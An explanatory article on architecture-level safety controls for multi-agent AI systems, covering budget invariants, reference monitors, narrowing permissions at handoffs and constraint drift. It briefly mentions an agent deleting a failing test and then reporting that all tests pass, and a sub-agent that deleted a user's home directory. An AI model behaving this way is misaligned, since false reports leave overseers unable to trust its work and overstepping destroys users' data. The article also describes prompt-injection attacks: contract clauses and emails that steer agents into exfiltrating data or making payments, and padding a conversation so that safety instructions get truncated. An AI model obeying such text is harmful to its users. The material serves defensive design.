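# Architecture-level safety controls for multi-agent AI systems

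## What architecture-level controls are and why safe agents can form an unsafe system

Architecture-level safety controls are safeguards that engineers build into the software and infrastructure around a group of AI agents, and they work regardless of what any one model decides. Examples include a spending limit that a payment server enforces and a switch that cuts off every agent's access to a company's accounts. Much of the engineering predates today's AI and comes from databases, computer security and financial exchanges. The new problem is containing language models that plan, bargain, spend money and pass work to each other with little human attention.

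Architecture-level safety is a separate subject from the safety of single models because agents that each behave acceptably alone can do harm together. Two purchasing agents can overdraw a shared account even if both checked the balance first. Rival sellers' pricing agents can drift towards high prices without anyone instructing them to.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

An agent here means a large language model (a program that generates text, including plans and commands) running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop. A program that sends a document through a language model in a few fixed steps is therefore a workflow rather than an agent.

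The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it turns the text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text for the model's next step. The services this code can operate, such as a search engine or a payment interface, are the agent's tools. For example, the model has no direct access to a bank account, but it can output a request to pay, which conventional software may or may not carry out. Architecture-level controls are placed between the request and the action.

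A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Agents can affect each other by sending messages, editing the same file, or spending from the same account. If they share only a file or an account, the agents might have no record of each other. They can also have the same design. For example, if a company runs two separate copies of an expenses agent for two employees, and both copies spend from the same account, the company has a multi-agent system.

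In many such systems an orchestrator, which can be an agent or a plain program, splits up a task, assigns the pieces and collects the results. A handoff occurs whenever one agent passes a task, result or request to another. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

### One rule at four levels

The company that develops a model can try to train it to follow the rule "do not spend over the budget" by rewarding careful spending across thousands of practice tasks. The trained model tends to spend carefully, but it cannot have learned a particular firm's budget for the current quarter, because that budget did not exist when training ended.

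The firm can write the figure into the prompt, the text that describes the agent's job. This is an instructed constraint, and the agent may misread, ignore or lose it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software cuts some of it, often the beginning, where the safety instructions are. An attacker can cause this deliberately by filling the conversation with harmless chat until the instructions are cut, and then sending the malicious request.

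The rule can also be part of the organisation's policy. For example, a finance manual can forbid overspending and name the manager who will be held responsible if it happens. This binds people, but it doesn't block an excessive payment as it is being made.

At the architecture level, the payment service keeps a running total and rejects any request that would take the total over the limit. This is an enforced constraint because the payment fails even if the agent has forgotten the rule, misunderstood it or absorbed an attacker's instructions. The service doesn't check whether a purchase is sensible, so it will approve $900 for something useless. Training and prompts still matter because they affect which requests the agent makes.

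In one common arrangement, a second language model reads each proposed payment and approves or rejects it. This judge is part of the architecture because it sits outside the acting agent, but it is harder to classify than other controls because its verdict is another model output. It can catch a foolish purchase that nobody could have described in a rule beforehand. But Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, objects that systems built this way follow the judge's recommendation with no consequence if it is wrong. A limit that a program can check by addition probably doesn't need a model's judgment.

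### Constraints, monitoring and recovery

Architecture-level controls do three jobs. Constraints limit which actions can take effect. Monitoring tracks the running system and raises an alarm or intervenes. Recovery stops the activity, undoes what it can and repairs the rest.

Reid and colleagues sort controls along a causal chain, which runs from a risky condition of the deployment, through a failure, to the harm that follows. A prevention control acts before the failure happens. A recovery control acts on a failure already under way, and for them that includes detecting it as well as limiting the damage. They add assurance activities, which test whether the other controls work, and foundational controls, such as agent identities and logs, on which the others depend. On a shared budget the two vocabularies line up roughly like this:

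| Job | Example on a shared budget | Category in Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The payment service rejects a request that would exceed the total | Prevention |
| Monitoring | An alert goes out when hourly spending jumps | Usually recovery |
| Recovery | Staff freeze the account, cancel orders and claim refunds | Recovery |
| Record-keeping | A ledger ties each payment to one running copy of an agent | Foundational |
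| Testing | Engineers submit oversized requests and check that they fail | Assurance |

Monitoring does not fit neatly into one category. Reid and colleagues class a live map of the traffic between agents as prevention, presumably because an overseer watching it may step in early. They class the review of agents' messages for signs of collusion as recovery.

Assurance is the category a firm can most easily skip. One proposed test is to slip known-bad outputs into a human approver's queue and count how many the approver catches. A firm that has never done this doesn't know how reliably its approvers catch bad outputs.

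They don't prescribe a standard set of controls, because the right choice depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The same failure can therefore justify very different controls in two deployments.

### Who can impose a control

The payment service works as a control because one company runs it and every agent has to go through it. Neither condition always holds, so Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance shared by any two interacting agents.

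Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. An internal help-desk system is a typical case. The organisation can change any agent's permissions, put a checkpoint on any link and shut down the whole system on its own authority.

Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as an online marketplace. Each organisation still manages its own agents, but controls on the traffic between agents have to come from the agreement or the shared infrastructure, and for some harms nobody else has a motive to provide them. Price collusion is the clearest case, because a seller makes money when its agent colludes successfully. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared agreement to make the controls compulsory.

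Open environments have no common authority. An organisation can limit its own agents' tools, the counterparties they deal with and the sums they stake, but it cannot make another party's agent keep logs, prove its identity or stop. When a failure spreads through shared infrastructure, such as a public registry of agent tools, no single operator can halt it. Reid and colleagues see two options for firms operating in these environments, which are to restrict their agents to a narrow task or to join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues judge the infrastructure for those standards largely immature.

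The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its models, regardless of how capable they are. It can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service system on the assumption that customers will type their own messages, and a customer delegates the conversation to their own agent. The system now includes an agent that the retailer does not govern, so controls designed for full authority no longer cover the whole system. Something similar can happen inside a firm, because the "organisation" in these definitions may be a division or team with its own interests.

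### Why safety does not compose

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the predecessor of the 2026 report, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." A small example, adapted from one of Sterling's, proves this.

A company account holds $100,000. Two agents buy supplies from it, and each follows a sensible rule: read the balance, and never spend more than it shows. Each has a legitimate purchase of $60,000 to make. Agent A reads $100,000. Agent B reads $100,000. A pays, then B pays, and the company has committed $120,000. (In Sterling's version the purchases are $45,000 and $60,000, which also breaks the limit.) Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

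1. Whoever certifies an agent as safe looks at how it acts on the information it has. Both agents pass, since $60,000 is less than $100,000.
2. The company's rule is about total spending. Sterling calls a rule of this type, which must hold for the state of the whole system at all times, an invariant.
3. Each agent sees only part of that state. The other agent's pending purchase is not in it.
4. Time passes between reading the balance and paying, and nothing makes the agents take turns.
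5. So there is a possible run of events in which each agent keeps its own rule and the system breaks the company's.

Let *B* be the balance and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the amounts the two agents spend. If both agents read the full balance, their rules guarantee only that *x*₁ ≤ *B* and *x*₂ ≤ *B*, so the total *x*₁ + *x*₂ can be as high as 2*B*. The company needed *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *B*. With *n* agents the limit on total spending rises to *nB*, so each agent the company adds increases the possible overspend by *B*.

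The outcome depends on the order of events. Each agent reads the balance and then pays, so these four actions can occur in six orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other begins, and the later agent reads $40,000 and does not pay. In the other four, both agents read the balance before either pays, and the account is overdrawn. The six orders are not equally likely, so these counts do not give the probability of an overdraft. Language-model agents are prone to this problem because one may plan for several minutes between reading the balance and paying, and the other can read the same balance during that time.

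Two employees with company cards can also produce the failure in this example, which database researchers call write skew, a term Sterling takes from Berenson and colleagues. Reid and colleagues point out that with AI agents, failures unfold faster than a person can intervene, and a firm may run many copies of one design, so a single flaw repeats across all of them.

Even if an agent that pays on an old balance is considered unsafe, changing the agent can't fully fix the problem. Checking again immediately before paying leaves less time for the balance to change, but it can still change. Preventing that requires the check and the payment to happen as one indivisible step. Only the payment service can offer that, so the fix has to be made in the architecture.

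A better approach is to choose individual spending limits that add up to no more than the shared budget. If each agent is capped at $50,000, the two cannot exceed the budget, whatever order they act in and even if they never communicate. The slogan that safety does not compose is therefore slightly too strong. Safety does compose when the agents' limits jointly imply the system's limit, but someone has to design them that way, and testing the agents one at a time will not show whether anyone did. Fixed caps also block some purchases that the budget could cover. A cannot make its $60,000 purchase even on a day when B buys nothing, which is a reason to let agents reserve part of a shared budget before they spend it.

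The argument establishes that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. It also covers fewer cases than people sometimes apply it to. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many multi-agent failures start with an ordinary mistake by one agent that others accept and build on. These are cases of safe agents forming an unsafe system only if an agent working alone can make an occasional mistake and still count as safe, as it must with current models. A market crash in which many trading agents sell on the same signal is closer to the budget example, since each sale may be reasonable. On frequency, Reid and colleagues cite a study in which Cemri and colleagues attributed roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents.

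### Fewer agents, better models, or an orchestrator

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to choose a different design. If one agent makes all the purchases, one after another, the overspend cannot happen, as Sterling acknowledges. A pipeline whose steps run strictly in sequence also prevents it. Reid and colleagues list "consider whether a workflow would do" among their controls against spreading errors. This is good advice as a default, and a designer who wants several agents should be able to explain what the extra ones are for.

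However, a single agent that does every job needs every permission, so one bad step can affect everything. Sterling therefore prefers narrow roles, in which each agent sees and affects only what its work requires. A single agent can still misread its instructions or misuse a tool. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that fixed workflows pass errors from one step to the next much as groups of agents do, and that several agents voting on an answer can sometimes correct one agent's mistake. A firm can decide how many agents it runs itself, but it has no say over the ones its customers and suppliers bring, so using a single agent is not always an option.

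Better models alone would not prevent the failure in the budget example, because neither model made an error. The balance was correct when each agent read it, and no model could have inferred the other agent's purchase from it. A more capable agent might think to message the other one first, but each could announce a $60,000 purchase before receiving the other's message. The agents therefore need a settled procedure for who goes first. That procedure is part of the system's design, and it works only as long as both models follow it.

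Better models help when the trouble starts with a mistake. Barrak, whom Reid and colleagues cite, studied a chain of three agents that planned, executed and criticised a piece of work, and found that a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, so a better planner helps every later step. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that fail because they lack ability from agents that "fail competently". More ability does not fix the second kind of failure, in which an agent pursues its own assigned goal so well that the whole system does worse.

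Whether an orchestrator solves the problem depends on how it is built into the system. If the other agents hold their own payment credentials, the orchestrator can detect the overspend only afterwards. If every payment needs its approval but the orchestrator is itself a language model, its weaknesses affect the whole system. The 2025 report describes orchestrators that divide a task badly or pick the wrong specialist, and the specialists seldom see enough of the task to notice.

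In Sterling's architecture, agents cannot change anything directly. They submit proposals to a meta-agent, which sees the state of the whole system, checks each proposal against a coded list of invariants, and is the only component that can change that state. Every decision adds an entry to a ledger that nobody can erase, and the entry for a refusal identifies the invariant the proposal would have broken. A's proposal for $60,000 passes, but B's fails because it would bring the total to $120,000. Sterling offers a mathematical proof that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker has shaped the proposals.

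Sterling acknowledges that the proof has limits. The system will enforce an invariant even if it was written incorrectly, and preventing bad outcomes does not ensure that the work gets done. Real software also has bugs, so Sterling recommends a further protective layer around each agent. Authority is another problem, because a supplier is unlikely to route its own agent's decisions through a customer's meta-agent. Within one organisation, the orchestrator can take on the meta-agent's role, provided that agents are actually forced to go through it.

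### What organisations were running in mid-2026

Most organisations had not yet built the systems this argument concerns. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and found that designed coordination among several agents was still rare. The evidence is thin because it comes from conversations, for which they thank ten people in the acknowledgements, rather than a survey, and the field changes by the month. The finding is still useful for correcting the impression that companies already run large societies of agents.

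Inside organisations, agents mostly helped staff with code, research and scheduling, where a person could review the output or a program could test it. Agents rarely coordinated with each other. Coding tools were the main exception, since some of them start several worker agents under an orchestrator to handle parts of a job in parallel. No observed organisation had yet deliberately connected agents across business functions through explicit protocols.

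Firms gave their public-facing agents strict limits and narrow tasks, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook. In some of these systems, one agent routed queries to a specialist agent. Often only one agent was active at a time, and the specialist received the original request in full, which left little room for misunderstanding. Most start-ups the authors knew of sold similarly narrow agents.

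Part of the caution comes from how organisations approve new systems. A conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything the system might do, and no such list exists for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, many projects therefore never leave the experimental stage, and those that do usually get through because someone has restricted the agent's possible actions enough for a conventional assessment to cover them. Restricting actions in this way is itself an architecture-level control, and probably the most widely used one.

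Interactions between agents can be common even when few are designed. Productivity agents that work for different employees already meet in the same documents, calendars and codebases, although nobody set out to connect them. The two buyers in the budget example are connected in the same way, since they share only an account and never exchange messages. Agents also come from outside the company. Consumers have begun to use general-purpose agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, to deal with companies' customer-service systems, and they can install these agents at home without approval from any risk department.

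## Permissions and how they pass from one agent to another

Restricting an agent's actions is fairly simple when one agent does all the work, because the firm can list the allowed actions and have ordinary code reject everything else. It gets harder when that agent hands part of its job to another. The second agent needs some authority, and the system has to set how much it gets and for how long.

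### A tool call, step by step

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, use an example that shows the mechanics well. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator passes the formatting to a worker agent. A malicious clause in the contract tells the reader to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside web address before formatting. Suppose the worker's model follows the clause. If the system checks tool calls against a policy, this is what happens:

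1. The model outputs a structured request that names an operation ("transmit"), some data and a destination. So far this is only text.
2. The surrounding code sends the request to a reference monitor, a program that every tool call has to pass through. The monitor looks up the worker's grant, which is a record of its permissions, in a table that no agent can edit.
3. The monitor compares the request with the grant. The grant must belong to this worker and still be active, and it must cover the purpose, the operation, the type of data and the destination.
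4. The outside address is not among the permitted destinations, so the monitor refuses and the tool never runs. It logs the refusal and the reason.
5. The worker receives the reason as text and can try something else.

If the worker's request is to send the finished summary to the user, every comparison succeeds and the tool runs. The monitor never reads the contract, so a more persuasive clause would not change the result. The comparison takes one or two microseconds. In one test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the forbidden request after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

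The type of data is a label such as "confidential contract", and the software that fetched the document has to supply it. When Tran-Truong and colleagues let the worker declare the labels itself, a hijacked worker could declare none.

The policy program that runs the check may also crash or time out, and the designer has to choose in advance what happens then. If the system fails open, the call goes through, so an attacker only has to break the checker to get a forbidden call through. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) fails closed, which means that any error in the policy engine blocks the action. However, a fault in that one small program can then stop every agent that depends on it. The check also can't block requests that never reach it, so the system needs network restrictions to keep workers from opening connections directly.

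Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare six places to check whether an agent's action is authorised. A check next to the model has access to the task and the conversation, but an agent can bypass it by reaching the tool another way. A check inside the service that performs the action is much harder to bypass, but the service often receives only a valid credential and no record of the task. The other four places lie in between: the orchestrator's own software, a wrapper around each tool, a gateway in front of the services, and the operating system. An operating-system sandbox can stop a command that wipes a disk, but it can't tell whether the user authorised an email. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks. A payment service is a good place to enforce a total budget, because that rule depends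 only on the total, but a rule such as "buy only what this project needs" requires a check with access to the project.

### Narrowing authority at each handoff

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked a coding agent to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent, traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system. The user's request had not authorised that access.

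The standard defence is to narrow authority at every handoff. Let *P*₁ be the set of permissions the sending agent holds, *P*₂ the set it passes on, and *N*₂ the set the new task needs. The rule is

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ∩ *N*₂

In words, the receiving agent gets at most the permissions that the sender holds and the task needs. If the receiver delegates again, to an agent whose task needs *N*₃, the same rule gives

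*P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ∩ *N*₃ ⊆ *P*₁ ∩ *N*₂ ∩ *N*₃

No agent in the chain can therefore hold a permission that was missing from the first grant, however long the chain becomes. Here is the contract example with a third agent added in the middle:

| Agent | Its task needs | It holds |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Whatever the user's request covers | Read, edit, send to user, send to internal archive, delegate |
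| Summariser | Read, edit, send to user, delegate | Read, edit, send to user, delegate |
| Formatter | Edit, send to user, send to internal archive | Edit, send to user |

If the malicious clause leads the summariser to request a formatter that can reach the outside address, the monitor refuses to create the grant, because the summariser doesn't have that permission itself. The same rule also stops the formatter from filing a copy in the archive as it is supposed to. This step is harmless and the user's request covers it, but the summariser never held the permission and so can't pass it on. The orchestrator has to file the copy itself or give the summariser a wider grant.

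Tran-Truong and colleagues apply the rule separately to purposes, data labels, operations and destinations, and require the number of further handoffs to fall at each step. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions and time limits to the possible restrictions. Revoking a grant also invalidates every grant derived from it, which matters for sub-agents that keep running after their parent stops. A fixed list of permitted destinations can't account for revocation. In five tests where the user had cancelled the task, such a list still let the worker send the data, while the monitor blocked the transfer each time.

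Code can verify only half of the rule. It can check that *P*₂ lies inside *P*₁ by comparing two lists, but *N*₂ depends on what the task needs, and a person or a template has to supply that. The monitor would accept a grant that copied all of the sender's permissions, as long as the number of further handoffs fell by one. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters by replaying 45 attacks against different initial grants. None succeeded against a carefully written grant, but 30 succeeded when they added one outside address "for convenience", even though the monitor worked correctly in both cases.

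### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example. An employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it runs the query.

With several agents, the request can arrive indirectly. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The orchestrator passes this instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only authorised reading. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the bank's software accepts the request. The bank has no way to discover that the instruction came from a stranger's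 email.

Language models are prone to this because, as Reid and colleagues point out, developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Instructions and data also both reach the model as text, so a sentence in an invoice can have the same effect as one from the user. Tran-Truong and colleagues planted instructions in the material that two open models read. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and the other in 44. Both models were small (7 and 3 billion parameters), so the best current models would probably do this less often. Surapani and colleagues accept that training reduces such mistakes, but they object to relying on it because it makes obedience more likely without guaranteeing it, and leaves no record of why the system allowed an action.

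The remedy is to treat a message from another agent as a request, never as proof of permission. Before the salary query runs, the system should check that both the employee and the agent may see the data. This check applies the intersection rule to the requester and the deputy.

Reid and colleagues want this check at every privileged action. One check at the start isn't enough because authority can change while agents work, such as when the user cancels or changes the task. A call that was valid earlier may no longer be, and a purchase made under outdated authority may still bind the company. But if a person has to approve every step, they will soon approve without reading. Surapani and colleagues would reserve human approval for actions such as payments and deletions and leave the rest to software.

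Even perfect checks on single actions miss some harmful combinations. An agent may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, but cause harm by emailing what it read. To catch this, the monitor has to track where the data came from. According to Surapani and colleagues, one of the main unsolved problems is how to limit what agents can learn by combining permitted sources.

### Constraint drift

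Authority can grow when a grant is too wide. It can also grow because a limit disappears on the way. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift: a rule that someone stated at the start no longer governs the action it was meant for. Their main example is a team of coding agents, in which drift can take five forms:

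- **Memory.** "Do not delete anything outside the auth folder" turns into "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary.
- **Authority.** Permission to inspect files becomes, after a handoff, permission to edit live settings.
- **Information flow.** A secret key ends up in a message between agents or in the input to a tool.
- **Accountability.** The log shows a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it.
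- **Pressure to succeed.** An agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests pass.

One proposal is to store each important rule as data that software can check, so that enforcement doesn't depend on an agent's memory. Each rule is a signed record containing a fingerprint of the original wording, a test that code can run, the scope, a priority, an expiry date and a version number. Before a critical action, the system works out what the action would read, change or disclose. It then checks that the agent is using the current version of the rules, that the agent's grant covers the action, that the data may go where the agent wants to send it, and that every rule's test passes. For example, the system would allow an edit to the login code with a failing test as evidence, but block a command that deletes the test.

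Li and colleagues support most of this design by argument alone. They sketch a proof that an action can happen only if every check passed, but the proof assumes that the system predicts each action's effects correctly and that the coded tests capture the rules. Their experiment estimated what a simplified version of the design would have caught in 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. A filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but sensitive data still passed between agents in 68.8% of runs. Checking each message and memory entry cut that second figure to 3.3%. The recorded agents couldn't react to having their messages censored, as live agents would, and the experiment didn't test delegation.

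In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) later tested this drift by studying the summaries that agent software writes when a conversation gets too long. Seven models each received a rule, worked for a while, and then got a request that would break it. They never broke the rule while it was still in view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one round of summarising. Violations of a rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 percentage points. The models still refused to disclose a customer's social security number, which their training already discourages, so the rules most at risk are those a firm sets itself.

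The fault was mainly in the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately used tight word limits, and in a separate comparison violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones, so the headline figure is towards the high end. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested stronger models on long tasks and also found that summaries lost some of the rules the agent couldn't re-read from disk, while keeping the information it could. Reinserting the rule after each summary brought violations back to zero in Chen's main test. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the rule is still only an instruction, so the agent can still break it.

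Xu and colleagues tested delegation with 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserves some actions. For example, the user asks for a draft referral letter, and the agents also have a tool that would fax it. None of the tasks involves an attack. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the increase. Networks of equal agents with no supervisor took a reserved action in 0.7% of tasks, but they completed 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the hierarchies.

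### Enforcing permissions with types and logic

Some designers want stronger guarantees than hand-written checks provide. Sterling's meta-agent comes with a proof that no proposal can break a declared invariant. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that write code. The programming language Scala 3 describes a piece of code with a type, which can include the capabilities the code holds. The compiler checks the type and rejects code that could reach the network without permission, so that code never runs.

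Other systems translate written policies into logical rules. *NOMOS* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo, a public test suite that hides malicious instructions in what an agent's tools return. Without protection, attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time against one model and 44.1% against another. With the compiled rules in place, none of the attacks that the benchmark counts succeeded on those tasks, but some attacks it doesn't count diverted payments to payees the user already had. On the travel tasks, one attack succeeded against the first model and two against the second. A false calendar event worked against both models because the compiled rule was weaker than the written clause.

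The translation from policy to code is a weak point, and proofs about the code don't help with it. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses logical rules, notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness." A wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. The rules need separate testing, preferably by someone who didn't write them.

*Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test of a policy than counting successful attacks. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and checks whether any permitted sequence of tool calls would achieve the attacker's goal. This measures the policy's strength separately from the model's own resistance to attack. Where the policy relies on another model's judgment, the test assumes that model approves everything.

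### A rule that code cannot decide

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks and found that code could enforce 74% of them, mostly through simple checks such as blocking all other tools until the customer has logged in. A rule such as "Do not mislead the customer" falls in the other 26%, which code could not enforce.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent whether returns are free. The agent answers that the shop pays the postage, which is true, but leaves out a $15 restocking fee. A permission check can't catch this, because the misleading reply has the same sender, purpose, type of data and destination as a complete one, and a monitor that ignores content must treat the two alike. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove this for a secret that leaks through a permitted public channel, and the same argument applies here. When they attacked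 45 workflows run by live agents, 9 leaked data despite the monitor, all through public code-review comments that the agents had permission to write.

Code can usefully check content only when it has something definite to compare it with. The shop can insert prices and return terms from its database instead of letting the model write them, attach the full fee schedule to any answer about returns, and reject a reply that promises a discount nobody approved. These measures would have prevented the omission in the example, but they don't fully enforce the original rule, because an agent can still mislead by choosing which true things to emphasise.

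That remainder needs a person or a second model. Li and colleagues accept this in their reply to the objection that many rules are too vague to encode, and ask for a checkable form only for rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead. A model acting as judge will catch some misleading replies, but it is still sensible to plan, as *Sapien* does, for the case where it approves every one, and to ask what harm would follow. An imperfect judge is probably acceptable if the customer can return the goods and get the fee back, but the shop needs some other protection for an irreversible sale.

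### The cost in blocked work

The monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built blocked none of 45 legitimate actions when the grants were well written. When they removed one permission that the task needed, or attached the wrong label to the data, it blocked all 45. They also tested a filter that stopped any message containing the secret. It prevented every leak, but the agents completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks, because most of those involved telling an authorised person about the confidential material. In Li and colleagues' recorded runs, the strictest policy likewise removed all forbidden data from the final answers, but it also removed all the permitted data. A more selective policy kept the permitted data but let forbidden data through in 1.7% of runs.

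Narrowing authority at every handoff can prevent agents from completing their tasks. Xu and colleagues compared two defences on their office tasks. Checking each pending action against the user's original request lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points. Passing a policy down the chain of agents and narrowing it at each handoff blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 points.

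This seems to contradict the clean result from Tran-Truong and colleagues, who also narrow authority along the chain. The tasks may explain the difference. Tran-Truong and colleagues drew their grants from templates for five known workflows, each with a single legitimate destination. The office tasks needed more than four steps on average, which gives more chances for a permission to be lost, as the archive permission was in the table above. Checking against the original request avoids that problem, but it would let a hijacked formatter do anything the user had authorised for the whole job. Xu and colleagues tested without attackers, so their figures don't include this risk. A firm that worries about both lost permissions and hijacked agents could check everything against the original request and narrow only the dangerous permissions, such as sending data outside the company.

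Blocking an action can help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes forbidden changes that silently corrupt a system's records and make the task fail, so blocking them improves the success rate. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), agents under attack completed more of their real tasks when the policy check was on, because the refusal message prompted the model to try something else.

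Overly strict policies have another drawback that these experiments don't cover. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field testing that people tend to write overly restrictive rules when the stakes are high, and that developers turn the protection off when those rules make the agents useless.

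## Checking plans and the work agents hand to each other

A permission check can confirm that a booking agent is allowed to buy a flight, but not that the flight leaves from the right city. Mistakes like this often start earlier, when one agent misreads a request or makes a bad plan and the next agent accepts the result as its starting point.

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence of plain text that is accurate but leaves out the departure city and ticket class. The booking agent assumes the contractor is an executive based at head office, as travelling employees usually are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If a third agent then books a taxi to the airport,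 it will take the departure city from the ticket and send the taxi to the wrong city too.

### How often later agents catch an early mistake

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured what happens to an error as it moves down a chain of three agents. A planner answers a multiple-choice question, an executor sees that answer and gives its own, and a critic sees both and gives the final one. Barrak ran eight line-ups of three models on 673 questions. Every question had a known answer, so Barrak could record whether each agent repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. The first agent's error rate depended heavily on the model and the subject:

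| Model in the planner role | Exam questions | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

Across all the line-ups, the planner was wrong 901 times out of 5,384. Barrak's accuracy figures imply that the final answer was wrong a little under 700 times, so the two later agents reduced the number of errors by a little under a quarter.

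Barrak's conclusion that a bad first step best predicts failure is less secure than it seems, because the "planner" gave a first answer instead of writing a plan. The scoring also counts every question that all three agents got wrong as the planner's failure, including any that were too hard for all of them. The result does show that the two later agents, each of which could correct the answer, left most of the first agent's mistakes uncorrected.

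### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every arrangement had the same computing budget.

| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" |
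|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Each sends its result to a program that joins the results without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns and reviews the work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

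The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. It doesn't show how many times more often each team failed than the single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often, and Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other properties of the teams, the column's amplification figure didn't significantly predict how many tasks a team completed.

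Independent agents still did clearly worst. Adding an orchestrator or debate brought performance back to about the level of a single agent, but took more than three times as many turns. The orchestrator seems to have helped most with lost information. Agents left out something already established in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently and in 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their work.

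The results behind these averages vary widely by task. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where several agents can research different parts of a question at once. They did 50% worse on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. An orchestrator is therefore a reasonable way to check work that splits naturally into parts, but adding one is not a good reason to split up other work.

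*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bounds the probability that a team fails when an orchestrator checks its agents' work. Suppose each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p*, and any surviving error ruins the result. Without checking, the team fails with probability at most *np*. If the orchestrator catches and removes a share *d* of the errors, the bound falls to *n*(1 − *d*)*p*. An orchestrator for four agents therefore has to catch three quarters of their errors before the bound is as low as one agent's failure rate. The bound assumes that the orchestrator catches the same share of every agent's errors, which is doubtful when some errors look more plausible than others.

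### A common list of failures

Many researchers classify these failures with a list that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the list sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups they fall into:

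- **System design.** An agent departs from its task or role, or nobody has defined when it should stop.
- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent ignores another's input, or the team drifts away from the task.
- **Task verification.** The system checks its results badly or doesn't check them at all.

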